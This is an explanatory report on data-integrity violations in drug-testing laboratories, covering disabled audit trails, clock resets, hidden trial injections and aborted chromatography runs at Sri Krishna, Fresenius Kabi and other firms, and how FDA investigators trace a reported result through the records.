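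The review shows that Karkhadi was not an isolated case, but it cannot establish what share of Indian laboratories hid results. India had about 600 plants registered with the FDA, and the agency inspected 97 times in the first ten months of 2014. At that rate, inspectors would need about five years to visit every plant once. Warning letters are public, but not every serious finding leads to one, and the FDA told Bloomberg that handling requests for more than four Form 483s at a time would make the process longer and more complicated.

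Plants already under a ban are a poor sample of the industry, since the FDA bans plants where it finds serious problems. The allegations also varied. The FDA wrote that workers at Smruthi Organics had blended failed batches with passing ones and destroyed the related documents. J.B. Chemicals, another company on Bloomberg's list of twelve, said it had closed its banned plant in 2010. The FDA had inspected that plant in 2013 to verify that it was no longer operating, and imposed the ban to keep out products made earlier. The twelve may therefore include at least one plant that provides little evidence about hidden test results.

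Brennan gives a less alarming picture. He reviewed 50 Form 483s issued to Indian manufacturers over about two years and found that most of the observations concerned relatively commonplace documentation or procedural problems. But he also describes analysts at Aarti Drugs who set their software to overwrite earlier chromatography data, and an Apotex laboratory that retested samples after failing or otherwise undesirable results. He does not say how many of the 50 forms described such practices.

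His sample has similar limits, and it overlaps with Bloomberg's. Both include Apotex, Hospira, Wockhardt and Sun, so the two reviews are not independent estimates. Neither compares Indian plants with plants elsewhere, and Able's laboratory in New Jersey had hidden failing results for years. An inspection could also miss the practice if staff deleted the evidence in time. RAPS reports that the FDA found Wockhardt had deleted all its trial injection data after an inspection of another of its plants in July 2013.

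## Disabled audit trails and shared logins: Sri Krishna in 2016 and later cases

At Toansa and Karkhadi, a reviewer could spot a replacement file because its creation time did not fit the rest of the run. That check works only if the computer's clock is right. At Sri Krishna Pharmaceuticals' plant in Hyderabad, analysts could change the clock. They also routinely switched the HPLC audit trails on and off and logged in as "Admin" without a password. An FDA investigator inspected the plant from 1 to 4 December 2014, and the agency set out the findings sixteen months later in warning letter 320-16-09, *Sri Krishna Pharmaceuticals Ltd* (2016).

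### What goes missing

When an audit trail is off, a result may still be genuine, but a reviewer cannot tell from the software whether it is the first version or a later one, or whether someone has deleted other results for the same sample.

When analysts share a login, the audit trail may show that someone deleted a file at 2:10 pm, but not who did it. Investigators don't know whom to question, and the firm can't tell whether one analyst or the whole laboratory is responsible. Work rosters and notebook signatures can narrow down who it was, although an analyst can sign for work that somebody else did.

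Administrator rights are more dangerous because they may allow a user to switch off the audit trail, reset the clock and delete files. Analysts who have these rights control the records that are supposed to be used to check their work.

These gaps do not prove that anyone falsified a result. Sri Krishna measured water content with an automatic titrator whose software could not record audit trails or give each user a separate account. The FDA objected to this but reported no false water results. An industry news item, *FDA Warning Letter*, describes a similar weakness at Guangxi Yulin Pharmaceutical in China, where analysts could alter or delete records on ultraviolet and infrared instruments without detection. To show falsification, investigators need further evidence, such as an admission or a failing result that survived. They found both in some of the cases below.

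### Injections a few seconds apart

According to the HPLC audit trail at Sri Krishna, one analyst injected eleven samples with identical or similar names about one to fifteen seconds apart, and a second injected eight similarly named samples about twelve to sixteen seconds apart. An HPLC injection normally takes minutes, so one instrument could not have run these samples properly at the times shown.

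The FDA did not explain how the times arose, but it reported that both analysts had changed the clock before reanalysing the samples. Suppose an analyst runs three 20-minute injections from 10:00 and dislikes the results. At 2 pm the analyst sets the clock back to 10:00 and runs them again:

| Injection | Clock time, first run | Clock time, second run | True time, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10:00:00 | 10:00:12 | 14:00:12 |
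| Sample 1 | 10:20:00 | 10:20:13 | 14:20:13 |
| Sample 2 | 10:40:00 | 10:40:14 | 14:40:14 |

If the analyst then deletes the first three files, the remaining three have normal creation times and intervals, so a reviewer who looked only at those would find nothing wrong. But if the audit trail was on, it would still contain both runs, with each pair of entries a few seconds apart.

This reconstruction fits the second analyst's times well, since a single reset would put every repeat about the same number of seconds after its original. The first analyst's times vary more, so that analyst may have reset the clock more than once. Either way, the analysts were caught because they left the audit trail on during these runs. If it had been off, the investigator would have needed a record timed by a different clock, such as a balance slip showing that someone weighed the sample in the afternoon.

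Neither analyst reported all the results. In its incident reports, the firm concluded that the first analyst had deleted 28 original files because of pressure fluctuations and ghost peaks, which are peaks that do not come from the sample. It concluded that the second had deleted trial injections of a standard and a sample because the peaks had a poor shape. These problems do occur in HPLC, but the incident reports contained no evidence for either explanation. The best evidence would have been in the deleted files, which an analyst with a real instrument fault would have had good reason to keep.

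The first analyst's batches supported a drug master file, a confidential technical file that a manufacturer submits to the FDA. The missing results therefore mattered to FDA reviewers as well as to the plant.

Another clue was a pair of nearly identical file names from October 2014, when an analyst injected two sets of samples for a study to validate an impurity method. One file was called P141007001.lcd, and another had the same name except for a space after the P. The digits appear to give the date, 7 October 2014, followed by the injection number. The software treats names that differ only by a space as different, but a reader could easily miss the space in a list. The analyst deleted the first set and put only the second in the validation documents.

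In this case, the analyst admitted to the investigator that he had planned to backdate the sample preparation records after the testing. The firm had no preparation data for either sample except balance slips. It later told the FDA that it had abandoned the study, but it was still using the method for routine tests.

### Comparing the logbook with the audit trail

Until October 2014, Sri Krishna's gas chromatograph sent its data to computers without audit trails. The firm said it had then turned them on, but the instrument's logbook listed later analyses that did not appear in the audit trail.

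To make this comparison, a reviewer looks for an audit-trail entry matching each logbook entry. If there isn't one, an analyst may have switched the trail off during the run or changed the clock so that the entry appears under another date. It is also possible that nobody did the test and the logbook entry is false. Finding the raw data file would help rule out that last explanation. An injection that appears in the audit trail but not in the logbook would point to an unofficial test.

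Sri Krishna did not explain the missing injections, and the FDA told it to compare the two records and account for every discrepancy. Even a complete comparison would not expose an analyst who switched the audit trail off and left the logbook blank.

An audit trail can also have gaps while the function is officially on. In a letter about another laboratory's chromatography server, the FDA described a folder named "Test" that had no audit trail enabled. Analysts could save and delete methods, sequences and injections there, and the investigator found that files created in the folder had disappeared. A reviewer who asked only whether the software had an audit trail could have missed the gap.

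Sri Krishna lost some records without any evidence of intent. In November 2014, the month before the inspection, the system for one HPLC instrument crashed and the firm lost all the data the system had collected, including the audit trail. The laboratory's backups did not include audit trails. The FDA treated the loss as a failure to back up data and did not allege that anyone caused the crash.

### The folder called "trails"

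Analysts kept trial injections on personal computers, separately from the reported results. One folder was named "trails", presumably a misspelling of "trials". It contained a chromatogram from an injection that an analyst had made for a batch's assay before the reported injection. Its injection number, ending in 141119009, was the same as that of the chromatogram used to release the batch, but the two chromatograms did not match and had different identified peaks.

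Sri Krishna replied that the trial injection was a blank, meaning solvent with no drug in it. But the copy of the chromatogram that the investigator collected during the inspection showed several peaks. The firm's reply included its own chromatogram of the same injection, with only two of those peaks visible. Its vertical axis had a different scale, and the FDA wrote that the chromatogram appeared to have been reintegrated.

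FDA Law Blog's *Another Data Integrity Warning Letter for an Indian Facility* interprets this as an allegation that the firm had falsified data specifically for its response, something the post's writer, a lawyer, had never seen before. That is a natural reading, though the FDA did not use the word "falsified" about the chromatogram. Blanks can have peaks, and changing the scale of a chromatogram is normal. But the firm gave no evidence that the sample was a blank and did not explain why its version differed from the investigator's. Without the copy taken in December, the FDA would have had only the firm's version.

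In another assay, someone had deleted the whole "trails" folder that held the original sample injection. Sri Krishna acknowledged that an analyst had deleted eight injections (a blank, six standards and a sample). The sample's file name ended in 008, which is consistent with it being the last of the eight. Because the firm acknowledged these deletions, this example is less open to dispute than the one involving the disagreement over the blank.

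### What Sri Krishna promised

The firm admitted that its analysts had turned the audit trails on and off and had used administrator privileges to change the time and date settings, overwrite injections by manipulating file names, and delete original data. It promised to restrict access, stop trial injections and install audit trails.

The FDA replied that activating audit trails and user controls was not enough to correct the problem. The agency still did not know what permissions the heads of IT and quality control had in each system, and a manager with full rights could undo the new restrictions.

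Some of the misconduct involved paper records, and an audit trail on the HPLC instruments would not have prevented it. The investigator found original pages from five batch records discarded outside the plant. Staff had copied the data onto revised pages and backdated them to the time of production. The quality unit had approved the replacement pages, and production and quality managers had allowed the practice.

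Much as it had with Sun, the agency asked for a full investigation of the inaccurate data and its causes. It also asked for an assessment of the risk to patients. It made very similar demands in its letters of 2025 and 2026.

A promise to turn on audit trails could also be unreliable. The FDA (2020) sent a warning letter to the Shriram Institute for Industrial Research, an Indian laboratory that tested drugs for other companies. After an inspection in August 2016, the institute had promised in writing to install HPLC audit trails, but it did not enable them until about 11 October 2019, when the FDA announced its next visit. Reviewers therefore could not use them to check the previous three years.

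### Shared logins at Ava

FDA's letter *Ava Inc* (2026) reports that Ava, a drug manufacturer in Willowbrook, Illinois, used a shared username and password for the HPLC equipment that tested its products for impurities. Analysts also had administrator privileges and could modify and delete data. When FDA investigators visited in October 2025, they found deleted gas chromatography sequences in a computer's recycle bin, some from stability tests and others from suitability checks.

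*Current FDA's Warning Letters on IT Topics* describes similar earlier access problems at USV Limited, where quality control staff shared HPLC logins and a single account for an X-ray diffraction instrument. They also shared the Windows password for a gas chromatography workstation, and users could delete data from analyses. *Unofficial HPLC Injections and Shared Common Login* reports that the FDA sent Tender Corporation a letter in 2020 about unofficial injections and a shared login.

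At Ava, the investigators discovered unreported tests even though the lab used a shared account. An analyst told them that one HPLC vial position was for trial injections. The instrument's activity log recorded each time it ran a sample from that position, with entries from October 2023 to October 2025. Ava had not saved the trial chromatograms for its active ingredients in its testing system, so the log was valuable evidence that the injections had taken place. However, the log did not contain the missing results, and because the account was shared, it did not show who had made the injections.

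For some finished products, the investigators did find the chromatograms. In one gas chromatography test, trial injections gave out-of-specification results. The analyst repeated the test from another position, got a passing result and reported only that. In an HPLC impurity test, both the trial result and the official result were within the limit, but the laboratory reported the lower one. This made the product look purer than the full data would, although the batch would have passed on either result.

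The investigators also found that an infrared instrument's audit trail had no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025, although the daily usage log and testing records showed drug tests during that time. An analyst said the system often crashed. Crashes might explain the gap, but they would not show that the recorded tests were genuine. The FDA did not accuse Ava of inventing the tests, and asked for a proper analysis of what the crashes had affected.

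Ava blamed the deleted sequences on an employee who had ignored the firm's procedure and training. Ava also said that a software update had let users bypass the access restrictions, and that the firm had disabled automatic updates. The FDA found the reply inadequate because Ava had not explained how managers would make sure the corrections worked.

The firm's explanation of the trial injections was weaker. It said the operator had broken company procedure by not recording or reporting an injection. But the gas chromatography procedure required a trial injection and described it as "only for information purposes", outside the raw data. An analyst who followed that procedure would have produced the sort of unreported result that the FDA objected to. The agency asked for an independent review of all trial injections over five years, and for details of how Ava would keep administrator rights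 from testing staff.

### What the letters of 2025 and 2026 establish

Recent FDA letters often combine poor computer controls with evidence of false records, but the false records may come from a different part of the plant. FDA's *International Laboratories Corp* (2025) concerns a Thai manufacturer whose analysts could alter or delete chromatography files and change test dates and times. Investigators documented many deleted raw data files. The clearest evidence of falsification came from interviews. The laboratory manager said the firm had fabricated several laboratory investigations it never performed, and a senior quality manager confirmed it had done so to prepare for the inspection.

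International Laboratories acknowledged that it lacked proper controls and promised improvements. The FDA said the firm had not reviewed every instrument or the full effect of the lost data. The agency had already sent the firm one warning letter for similar violations.

By contrast, the computer findings in FDA's *Mentha & Allied Products Private Ltd* (2025) concern an inadequate backup. The Indian firm's procedure called for archiving data to a cloud server, but the firm copied its chromatography data to a second hard drive in the same computer. That drive became corrupted, which may have affected data from February to September 2024. Mentha sent the drive to a contractor for recovery but did not work out which data were at risk. The FDA did not report that anyone at Mentha had switched off an audit trail, shared a login or deleted a failing chromatogram.

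Mentha's paper records were also poor. Investigators found torn batch records and a torn chromatogram. Operators filled in production records later from loose sheets that the firm did not keep. These practices make it easier to enter false data, but a late entry can still be accurate.

At the Mexican firm Laboratorios Jaloma, the gas chromatograph had no audit trail enabled and its files had inaccurate creation and modification dates, so a reviewer could not use either to reconstruct what had happened. Investigators could not find several data files in the computer's folders, and the firm had no backup, according to FDA's *Laboratorios Jaloma S.A. de C.V* (2026). The missing files might have contained failures, but the FDA did not establish that.

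The FDA did establish false records in Jaloma's microbiology laboratory. A microbiologist admitted under questioning to documenting routine samples that nobody had taken. The firm said it had bought new gas chromatography software, and it promised to validate the system, enable audit trails and back up its data. The FDA pointed out that this did not explain how Jaloma would trace its existing files.

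Control over system clocks also matters outside the chemistry laboratory. Fareva Amboise, a French manufacturer of sterile drugs, used counters to check for particles in the air where it filled containers. In September 2025 an FDA investigator saw that operators could change the system dates and alarm limits without restriction. According to FDA's *Fareva Amboise* (2026), the counters' memory contained failing results from the cleanest area, but the batch records contained only passing retests. The FDA called this apparent "data suppression". It did not say that an operator had changed the dates to hide the failures, and leaving out a printout would have been enough to hide them.

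The counters' history was also incomplete, because a vendor had deleted all earlier data during a calibration and Fareva had no backup. The firm promised retraining and new counters connected to a server. The FDA objected that Fareva had offered only retraining as an immediate remedy and had not committed to checking the batches already released.

At the Indian firm Shimoga Chemicals, as at Able two decades earlier, the quality unit did not review electronic data that contained a failing result. The firm made clomiphene citrate, an active ingredient, for US pharmacies to use in preparing medicines. According to FDA's *Shimoga Chemicals* (2026), one batch had a failing assay result from an unreported HPLC injection, and the firm reported a different result in the batch record. Shimoga had no procedure for reviewing electronic data, and it released the batch. It had documented no out-of-specification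 investigations in at least two years, which should itself have prompted a reviewer to check the chromatography files. The firm recalled the ingredient in May 2026, four months after the inspection.

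## Fresenius Kabi Oncology's Kalyani plant, 2013 to 2021: aborted runs and destroyed records

Fresenius Kabi Oncology, part of the German healthcare group Fresenius, made active ingredients for cancer drugs at its plant in Kalyani, West Bengal. Before an FDA inspection in January 2013, staff removed computers and papers from the plant and deleted spreadsheets, so investigators could not review any audit trails on those computers. The company pleaded guilty in 2021 to withholding records. By then the FDA had inspected the plant again and found a written company procedure that set out a different way of avoiding failing results.

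### The January 2013 inspection

Kalyani's laboratory, like Karkhadi's, made trial injections, and it kept the chromatograms in files labelled "test" or "demo". *Fresenius Kabi pays $50 million to settle criminal charges* (Oakes, 2021) quotes the July 2013 warning letter in which the FDA wrote that staff had made these injections before injecting the official samples and had used the results to conclude that batches met the specification. The unofficial injections may therefore have influenced decisions about batches as well as giving analysts a preview.

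Staff also retested samples without recording a reason and treated only the passing results as valid (Gaffney, 2013, *FDA Cracks Down on Indian Manufacturers, Citing New FDASIA Authority*). One employee denied several times that he had made trial injections or any others missing from the release records, but the firm later admitted that he had.

Employees told the investigators that all electronic raw data went automatically to a central server that quality control staff could not access. FDAnews' *Fresenius Kabi Oncology Warned for Blended Batches and Tricking Inspectors* reports that the investigators later found raw data in several folders on personal computers.

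Some other attempts at concealment were cruder. An employee tried to hide manufacturing records in his pocket. When an investigator noticed foreign material inside a piece of equipment, staff delayed access until someone had cleaned it. An employee then said the material had been a reflection of light, but the plant's own deviation report confirmed that foreign material had been there.

Staff had also blended a batch that failed its specification with one that passed, and certified the mixture. Suppose an impurity limit is 0.10 percent, and a plant mixes equal amounts of two batches containing 0.14 and 0.04 percent. The blend contains 0.09 percent and passes. If the batches are mixed evenly, that result is accurate, unlike one an analyst picked from several tests. But the batch record no longer shows that the process made a failing batch, so nobody looks for the cause.

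Fresenius told the FDA it had found no evidence that managers had asked for the blending. The agency considered this a further problem, because it meant employees could decide on their own to dispose of a failing batch this way.

### The removed equipment and the guilty plea

The FDA learned of the most serious misconduct from Fresenius, which also announced that it had identified many of the cited data problems itself (Fresenius, 2013). After the inspection, the company told the agency that staff had removed HPLC units and PCs from the plant while the investigators were there, "to conceal data manipulations". The FDA wrote that the same thing had apparently happened during past inspections. Investigators therefore probably walked through the laboratory, perhaps more than once, without realising that instruments were missing. They could have compared the instruments present with the plant's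 equipment list and calibration records, but staff had removed paper documents as well.

The plant had time to prepare because the FDA had announced its visit. *DOJ and FDA Target Companies That Undermine FDA Oversight* (Florence, 2021), a law firm's analysis of the case, says managers gave their instructions after receiving the notice. A year later the FDA went to Ranbaxy's Toansa plant unannounced.

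On 9 February 2021, prosecutors in Nevada unsealed a misdemeanour charge against the company for failing to provide certain records to FDA investigators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indian Cancer Drug Manufacturer Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $50 Million* described the events as allegations. After the company entered its plea on 23 March, the department's *Indian Cancer Drug Manufacturer to Pay $50 Million* stated them as fact, citing court documents. Plant management had directed employees to remove or delete records that would have revealed that the plant was breaking FDA requirements. Employees took computers, paper documents and other materials off the premises and deleted spreadsheets that contained evidence of the violations.

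Judge Jennifer Dorsey sentenced the company to pay a $30 million fine and forfeit another $20 million, and ordered it to set up a compliance and ethics programme. The fine could have reached $90 million, according to the Associated Press (2021).

The charge did not cover the trial injections, the unexplained retests or the blending, and the plea does not establish that any ingredient was defective. When records are gone, a narrow charge like this lets prosecutors punish the withholding without reconstructing every lost test. Otherwise a firm with bad enough records might gain by destroying them. Congress had also addressed this incentive in 2012, when it made a drug legally adulterated if its maker delays, denies, limits or refuses an inspection. As Florence explains, a firm can violate that rule through its conduct during an inspection alone.

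Fresenius (2021) gave a milder account, saying that "certain employees" had failed to provide relevant records. The company said it had notified the FDA immediately on discovering this and had dismissed the employees. It did not mention that plant managers had directed the concealment. The Justice Department did not accuse executives in Germany of knowing about the concealment, and in 2013 the FDA had written that senior management appeared unaware of the plant's deficiencies. Fresenius deserves credit for the disclosure, because the FDA might not otherwise have found out about the missing equipment.

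Fresenius had paused production in January 2013 and begun restarting it by July. British inspectors visited in April 2014, and their agency issued a *CERTIFICATE OF GMP COMPLIANCE OF A MANUFACTURER* (MHRA) for the plant.

### The abort procedure

FDA investigators returned from 15 to 24 May 2017. The laboratory now had a written procedure that let analysts abort a chromatographic run if they saw an apparent OOS result, before the instrument had injected all the planned samples. The quality control manager confirmed that analysts stopped HPLC runs if they "expect to invalidate" them later for an assignable cause (a specific, identifiable reason the test went wrong). In one example from FDA's *WARNING LETTER Fresenius Kabi Oncology Ltd MARCS-CMS 538641* (2017), an analyst watching a run on the screen saw an unknown impurity and aborted the sequence, although the instrument had not malfunctioned.

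The investigators documented about 248 aborted sequences. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Drugmaker ignored more than 200 bad quality tests, FDA says* reports that workers stopped them because they seemed likely to fail, but the FDA did not give a reason for each abort, and some may have followed real faults. The agency also did not give the total number of sequences or the period they covered, so the share that analysts aborted is unknown.

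### Why stopping a run selects results

Suppose a laboratory tests three batches for an unknown impurity, with a limit of 0.10 percent. It plans seven injections, and the analyst stops the run after the fourth:

| Injection | Result | What the laboratory could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Blank | No peaks | Whether the solvent or instrument is contaminated |
| 2. Standard | Normal | Whether the instrument is working at the start |
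| 3. Batch A | 0.05% | Whether batch A passes |
| 4. Batch B | 0.14% | Whether batch B passes |
| 5. Batch B, second solution | Not run | Whether the high result recurs in a separate preparation |
| 6. Batch C | Not run | Whether the same peak appears in another batch |
| 7. Standard | Not run | Whether the instrument was still working at the end |

Without the closing standard, the laboratory can plausibly treat the whole run as incomplete, so the 0.14 percent counts as part of an abandoned run rather than as a failing result. The analyst prepares new solutions and starts again. If the next run shows 0.09 percent for batch B, the analyst lets it finish, and the laboratory reports that result.

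The first four data files are still in the system, and the audit trail may record the abort command. But if analysts stop a run whenever they see a failure, every completed run will contain only passes, however poor the batches are. A reviewer who looks only at completed runs sees the same results as if the laboratory had deleted its failures.

As with Barr's retests, each new run gives a bad batch another chance to pass. Stopping the failing runs has the same effect as finishing them if the laboratory reports only the pass.

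The selection arises because the analyst looks for an error only when the result is bad. The analyst might also have left a solution in an ultrasonic bath for too long with a batch that passed, but nobody would stop that run. A fair rule would have the analyst stop a run for a named fault, such as a sudden loss of pump pressure, whether the results so far were good or bad.

In one respect, an aborted run is worse than a deleted one. A forensic specialist can sometimes recover a deleted file, but the injections skipped after an abort produce no data to recover. Those injections might have supported the analyst. A wrong result for the closing standard would have been evidence of an instrument fault, and a pass for the second solution of batch B would have made a mistake in preparing the first more likely.

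In 2013 an employee denied making trial injections, but by 2017 the procedure allowed analysts to stop a failing run, so they had no need to lie about doing so. An internal auditor who checked only whether analysts followed the procedure would have found nothing wrong.

### Why an unexpected result is not an assignable cause

The FDA accepts, as in its OOS guidance, that an analyst may stop preparing a sample after an obvious manual error. It also implied that a malfunction, such as an unstable system, could justify aborting an automated run.

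In both cases the analyst has evidence of a fault apart from the result itself. At Kalyani, analysts saw a high impurity and assumed that an earlier mistake had caused it. The FDA wrote that an unexpected result "does not constitute an 'assignable cause'", and neither does the assumption that such a cause exists. Treating either as one would be circular, because the only evidence of the error would be the result it was used to invalidate, and a laboratory could dismiss every failure that way.

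The FDA told the firm to let automated sequences run to completion, whatever appeared on the screen, because letting a run finish takes little effort and the analyst can still argue afterwards that it was invalid. The drawback is that an experienced analyst can sometimes tell from the shape of a chromatogram that something has gone wrong, and finishing such a run wastes solvent and instrument time.

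### The company's reply

A Fresenius representative said that the tests "were aborted due to technical reasons" and that the ingredients made at Kalyani were within specification, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Fresenius says APIs made at plant criticized by US FDA* (2018). He said the FDA's observations concerned documentation and analytical procedures. Brennan's *FDA Warns Fresenius Kabi API Manufacturing Plant* (2018) quotes the same reply but wrongly connects it with a letter the FDA had sent to another Fresenius plant, at Baddi, about a sterility failure.

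Technical faults may explain some of the 248 aborts, but not the FDA's detailed example, in which the instrument was working. That explanation is also hard to reconcile with the firm's procedure, which listed an apparent OOS result as grounds for stopping a run. The firm committed to correcting the procedure in its reply to the FDA.

The firm had also not reinjected the original solutions to look for a laboratory error. It said the solutions in about nine of the investigators' examples were not stable enough, but the FDA pointed out that the firm's own validation data showed some of them were stable at room temperature.

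Reviewers can check a stated technical fault against the chromatogram, as in a later case at another Indian firm. *WARNING LETTER Windlas Healthcare Private Limited MARCS-CMS 595494* (2020) reports that Windlas Healthcare cancelled a run, citing an "oven leak error", but the chromatogram showed impurities that would have failed the specification. The firm invalidated two further runs in April 2019 because the relative standard deviation failed, then reported a passing result from a fourth solution. Excessive variation can be a legitimate reason to reject a run, and the oven may have leaked, but the FDA objected that the firm had not adequately investigated the failures.

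The claim that Kalyani's ingredients were within specification depends partly on the disputed tests. If analysts stopped runs that were failing, the remaining passes are poor evidence that the batches were good, but the FDA did not show that the batches were bad.

Kalyani's handling of completed tests gives another reason for doubt. After two batches failed an impurity test, the laboratory suggested that the solution had been left too long in an ultrasonic bath, which heated it and broke down the drug. But the analyst had used the bath only briefly, and the firm's own studies showed little breakdown even at extremely high temperatures. When a stability test failed, the laboratory blamed contamination without finding a source. It set aside the failures, including one that a second analyst had obtained from a fresh sample, and reported the average of six retests. The firm did not investigate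 whether production had caused the failure in either case, although FDA guidance requires this when the laboratory cannot prove an error.

The laboratory blamed another failure on a brand of vial that it had used for at least six months. The vials may have been the cause, but the firm changed only that test's method and did not check whether they affected its other tests. The FDA listed the case as an example of test methods that were not robust and called the firm's correction insufficient.

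### The reviews the FDA ordered

The FDA told Fresenius to review every OOS result it had invalidated for products on the US market, including results from tests done during production, and to assess whether the evidence for invalidating each one was conclusive. If the evidence proved a laboratory error, the firm had to identify other laboratory methods with the same weakness. If it did not, the firm had to examine production, including the batch records, raw materials and history of earlier failures.

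The FDA separately ordered the firm to evaluate every interrupted or aborted chromatographic run and its possible effect on ingredients already released. This second review was needed because a run that an analyst stopped early might never have become an official OOS result, and would then be missing from the list of invalidated results. The firm also had to rewrite its procedure and improve its investigations at all Fresenius Kabi facilities. The FDA noted that Fresenius had promised specific corrections after the 2013 letter, and strongly recommended that it hire an outside consultant.

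Partial files survive an abort, so a reviewer can look at the last result on the screen before each abort and check the instrument's records for a fault at that time. The reviewer can also compare how often failing results appear just before an abort and in completed runs. A large difference would suggest, but not prove, that analysts were reacting to the results, because a leak or an air bubble can cause a false peak and also be a good reason to stop the run.

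## How FDA investigators review a chromatography system, and what they miss

The FDA's instructions for pre-approval inspections are in compliance program 7346.832. The agency rewrote them because its inspectors had looked only at paper printouts during seven such inspections of Able Laboratories (Spectroscopy, 2023). Spectroscopy's *Do You Understand FDA's Updated Approach to Pre-Approval Inspections* reports that the FDA issued the new version in May 2010 but did not fully apply it until May 2012, which left time to train inspectors on electronic records.

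Within the next three years, investigators found deleted and overwritten files at Karkhadi, Toansa and Sri Krishna. The training may have helped, but the FDA was also changing its methods abroad. Baker (2025), a former investigator who worked in the agency's foreign offices from 2012, told a US Senate committee that he and his colleagues had developed forensic techniques for searching computers and had dug through piles of garbage.

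### What the pre-approval programme covers

The FDA has since revised the programme several times. RAPS (2020) reported that the 2019 revision added signs of possible data problems and suggested ways to widen an inspection. FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2022) added alternatives to visiting a plant. The current version, FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), took effect on 10 August 2026.

Inspectors now have four objectives in a pre-approval inspection: to check whether the plant is ready for commercial production, whether its work matches the application, whether its data are reliable, and whether the company manages drug development well. They must audit the data in every such inspection, though the depth of the audit depends on what they find.

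However, the FDA can approve an application without a new inspection. Its staff weigh the risks of the product, the process and the plant's history, and may rely instead on a foreign regulator's report, a remote evaluation or records they request from the firm. RAPS's *FDA revises compliance guide on pre-approval inspections for pharmaceuticals* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying solely on site visits. Hidden tests are harder to find this way, because a firm that answers a records request can send the official sequence and leave out the hidden tests in the next folder. PIC/S's *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021), a guide for inspectors from an international group of medicines regulators, limits remote inspections to assessing how a firm governs its data, since verifying the data normally requires a site visit.

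The programme distinguishes between the factual and contextual integrity of data in an application. Data have factual integrity if they match an original record, for example when the peak area on a chromatogram gives the reported assay value. They have contextual integrity if the surrounding records support them, for example when the full sequence includes all the assayed samples and no failing values. In the invented assay from the first section, the afternoon result of 91.2 percent has factual integrity but lacks contextual integrity, because the morning result of 89.0 percent was not reported.

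Inspectors who find a pattern of unreliable data should consider extending the inspection to drugs already on the market. Significant data problems are also grounds for recommending that the FDA withhold approval.

### Following one result back through the records

The programme specifies what inspectors should compare, but not the order in which they should work. The sequence below combines the programme's instructions with the FDA's 2018 data integrity guidance, the PIC/S guide and checks that worked in earlier cases.

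1. **Choose a reported result.** The programme recommends stability, dissolution, content uniformity and impurity data. A result just inside its limit is a good choice, because retesting until a batch passes tends to produce such results.
2. **Open the raw data file in the chromatography data system (CDS) and recalculate the result.** This includes checking the weights, the standard and the integration settings. Chromatography Online's *What Are Orphan Data* describes an auditor's aim as being able to trace any result back to its chromatography data, integration and sample records.
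3. **List every injection of that batch since the laboratory received the sample.** Searching only for the full batch number is not enough, since Karkhadi's analysts used its last three digits. Every injection should lead either to a reported result or to a documented reason for leaving it out.
4. **Compare the list with records made outside the CDS.** These include the sample receipt, the balance slips and the instrument logbook.
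5. **Read the audit trail.** The investigator looks for deleted or renamed files, reprocessing, changes to the sequence and periods with no entries. PIC/S also advises inspectors to check that the trail really does record known changes and deletions, which a laboratory can demonstrate with a dummy file.
6. **Search other places where data could be.** Investigators in earlier cases found unreported injections in test folders, on personal computers and in a recycle bin.
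7. **Check user rights and clocks.** The investigator finds out who can delete files, switch off the audit trail or change the time, and whether analysts share accounts. If a system serves several countries, its records may also need to include the time zone.
8. **Interview the analyst.** The programme tells inspectors to identify the people involved in any discrepancy and work out what they did or failed to do.

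Suppose that in the invented assay the analyst deleted the morning files at 11:55. These records might remain:

| Record | Morning run, not reported | Afternoon run, reported |
|---|---|---|
| Worksheet | No entry | 91.2%, passes |
| CDS data folder | No files | Nine files, from 13:40 |
| CDS audit trail | Nine files created from 9:10, deleted at 11:55 | Nine files created |
| Instrument logbook | Same lot, 9:00 to 11:40 | Same lot, 13:30 to 16:15 |
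| Balance slips | 8:35 | 13:05 |
| Tablet count | 20 missing without explanation | 20 used |

An analyst could switch off the audit trail, leave the logbook blank and throw away the morning slip. The tablet count would still be short, provided the analyst had ground new tablets for the second test and somebody had counted the tablets when they arrived. But 20 missing tablets do not prove that a test failed, since the analyst may have spilled the powder. Each mismatch is a reason to ask for an explanation and check it against other records.

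FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2026) tells investigators to record facts on the Form 483 and leave out opinions, conclusions and the word "violative", so an investigator who found all this would not write "fraud". Each observation must also rest on the law or regulations, such as the requirement for complete laboratory data, and not on published guidance alone.

### What the 2018 guidance asks of a laboratory

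The 2018 guidance is therefore mostly useful for explaining how the agency reads the older rules. In it, the FDA says that audit trails include records of system-level actions, such as attempts to log in or rename a file, as well as changes to the data. If an analyst reprocesses a chromatogram, the laboratory should document why. PIC/S adds that the trail should contain both the old and new values.

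The people who review a record should also review its audit trail for changes to the data. The FDA compares this to looking at cross-outs on paper. If the regulations specify when the data must be reviewed, the same timing applies to the audit trail, so a laboratory must review the audit trail for a batch's test results before the batch is released. If the regulations don't specify a time, the firm may choose one based on risk.

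According to the lawyer Sklamberg's slides in *Data Integrity* (2018), the FDA's 2016 draft listed changes that reviewers should check regularly, including changes to run sequences and sample identification. The final version omits this list, which gives firms more freedom but gives reviewers less help in deciding which of several thousand entries matter.

Under the guidance, a chromatography data system should save data to durable storage after each injection and each processing step, even if the injection is incomplete or aborted. If the system kept the data in temporary memory until the end of a run, an analyst who saw a failure on the fourth injection could close the program and leave no file. The audit trail should also capture aborted injections, and the laboratory should investigate and justify them. Both recommendations would have applied to the runs that analysts stopped at Kalyani.

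Most analyses should not regularly need reprocessing, and the laboratory must keep every result, including the ones it replaces. The system administrator should be independent of the people responsible for the data. Shared accounts are acceptable only for viewing, because a reviewer who signs off a record must be identifiable.

### When a test injection is legitimate

An HPLC instrument needs time to stabilise, so analysts have good reason to inject something before an official run. The United States Pharmacopeia requires standard solutions for the suitability check, and the FDA expects the laboratory to follow a written procedure for it.

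The FDA treats it as a violation to disguise testing into compliance by injecting the actual sample in a test, preparation or equilibration run. A laboratory may use real product for a suitability check only if the material is a properly characterised secondary standard, comes from a different batch from the one under test, and is used according to a written procedure. Requiring a different batch removes the temptation to use the check as a trial run, because the injection doesn't show the analyst how the batch under test will perform.

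The laboratory must keep the data in every case. An analyst who injects a genuine standard and then deletes the file breaks the recordkeeping rules and destroys the best evidence that the injection was harmless.

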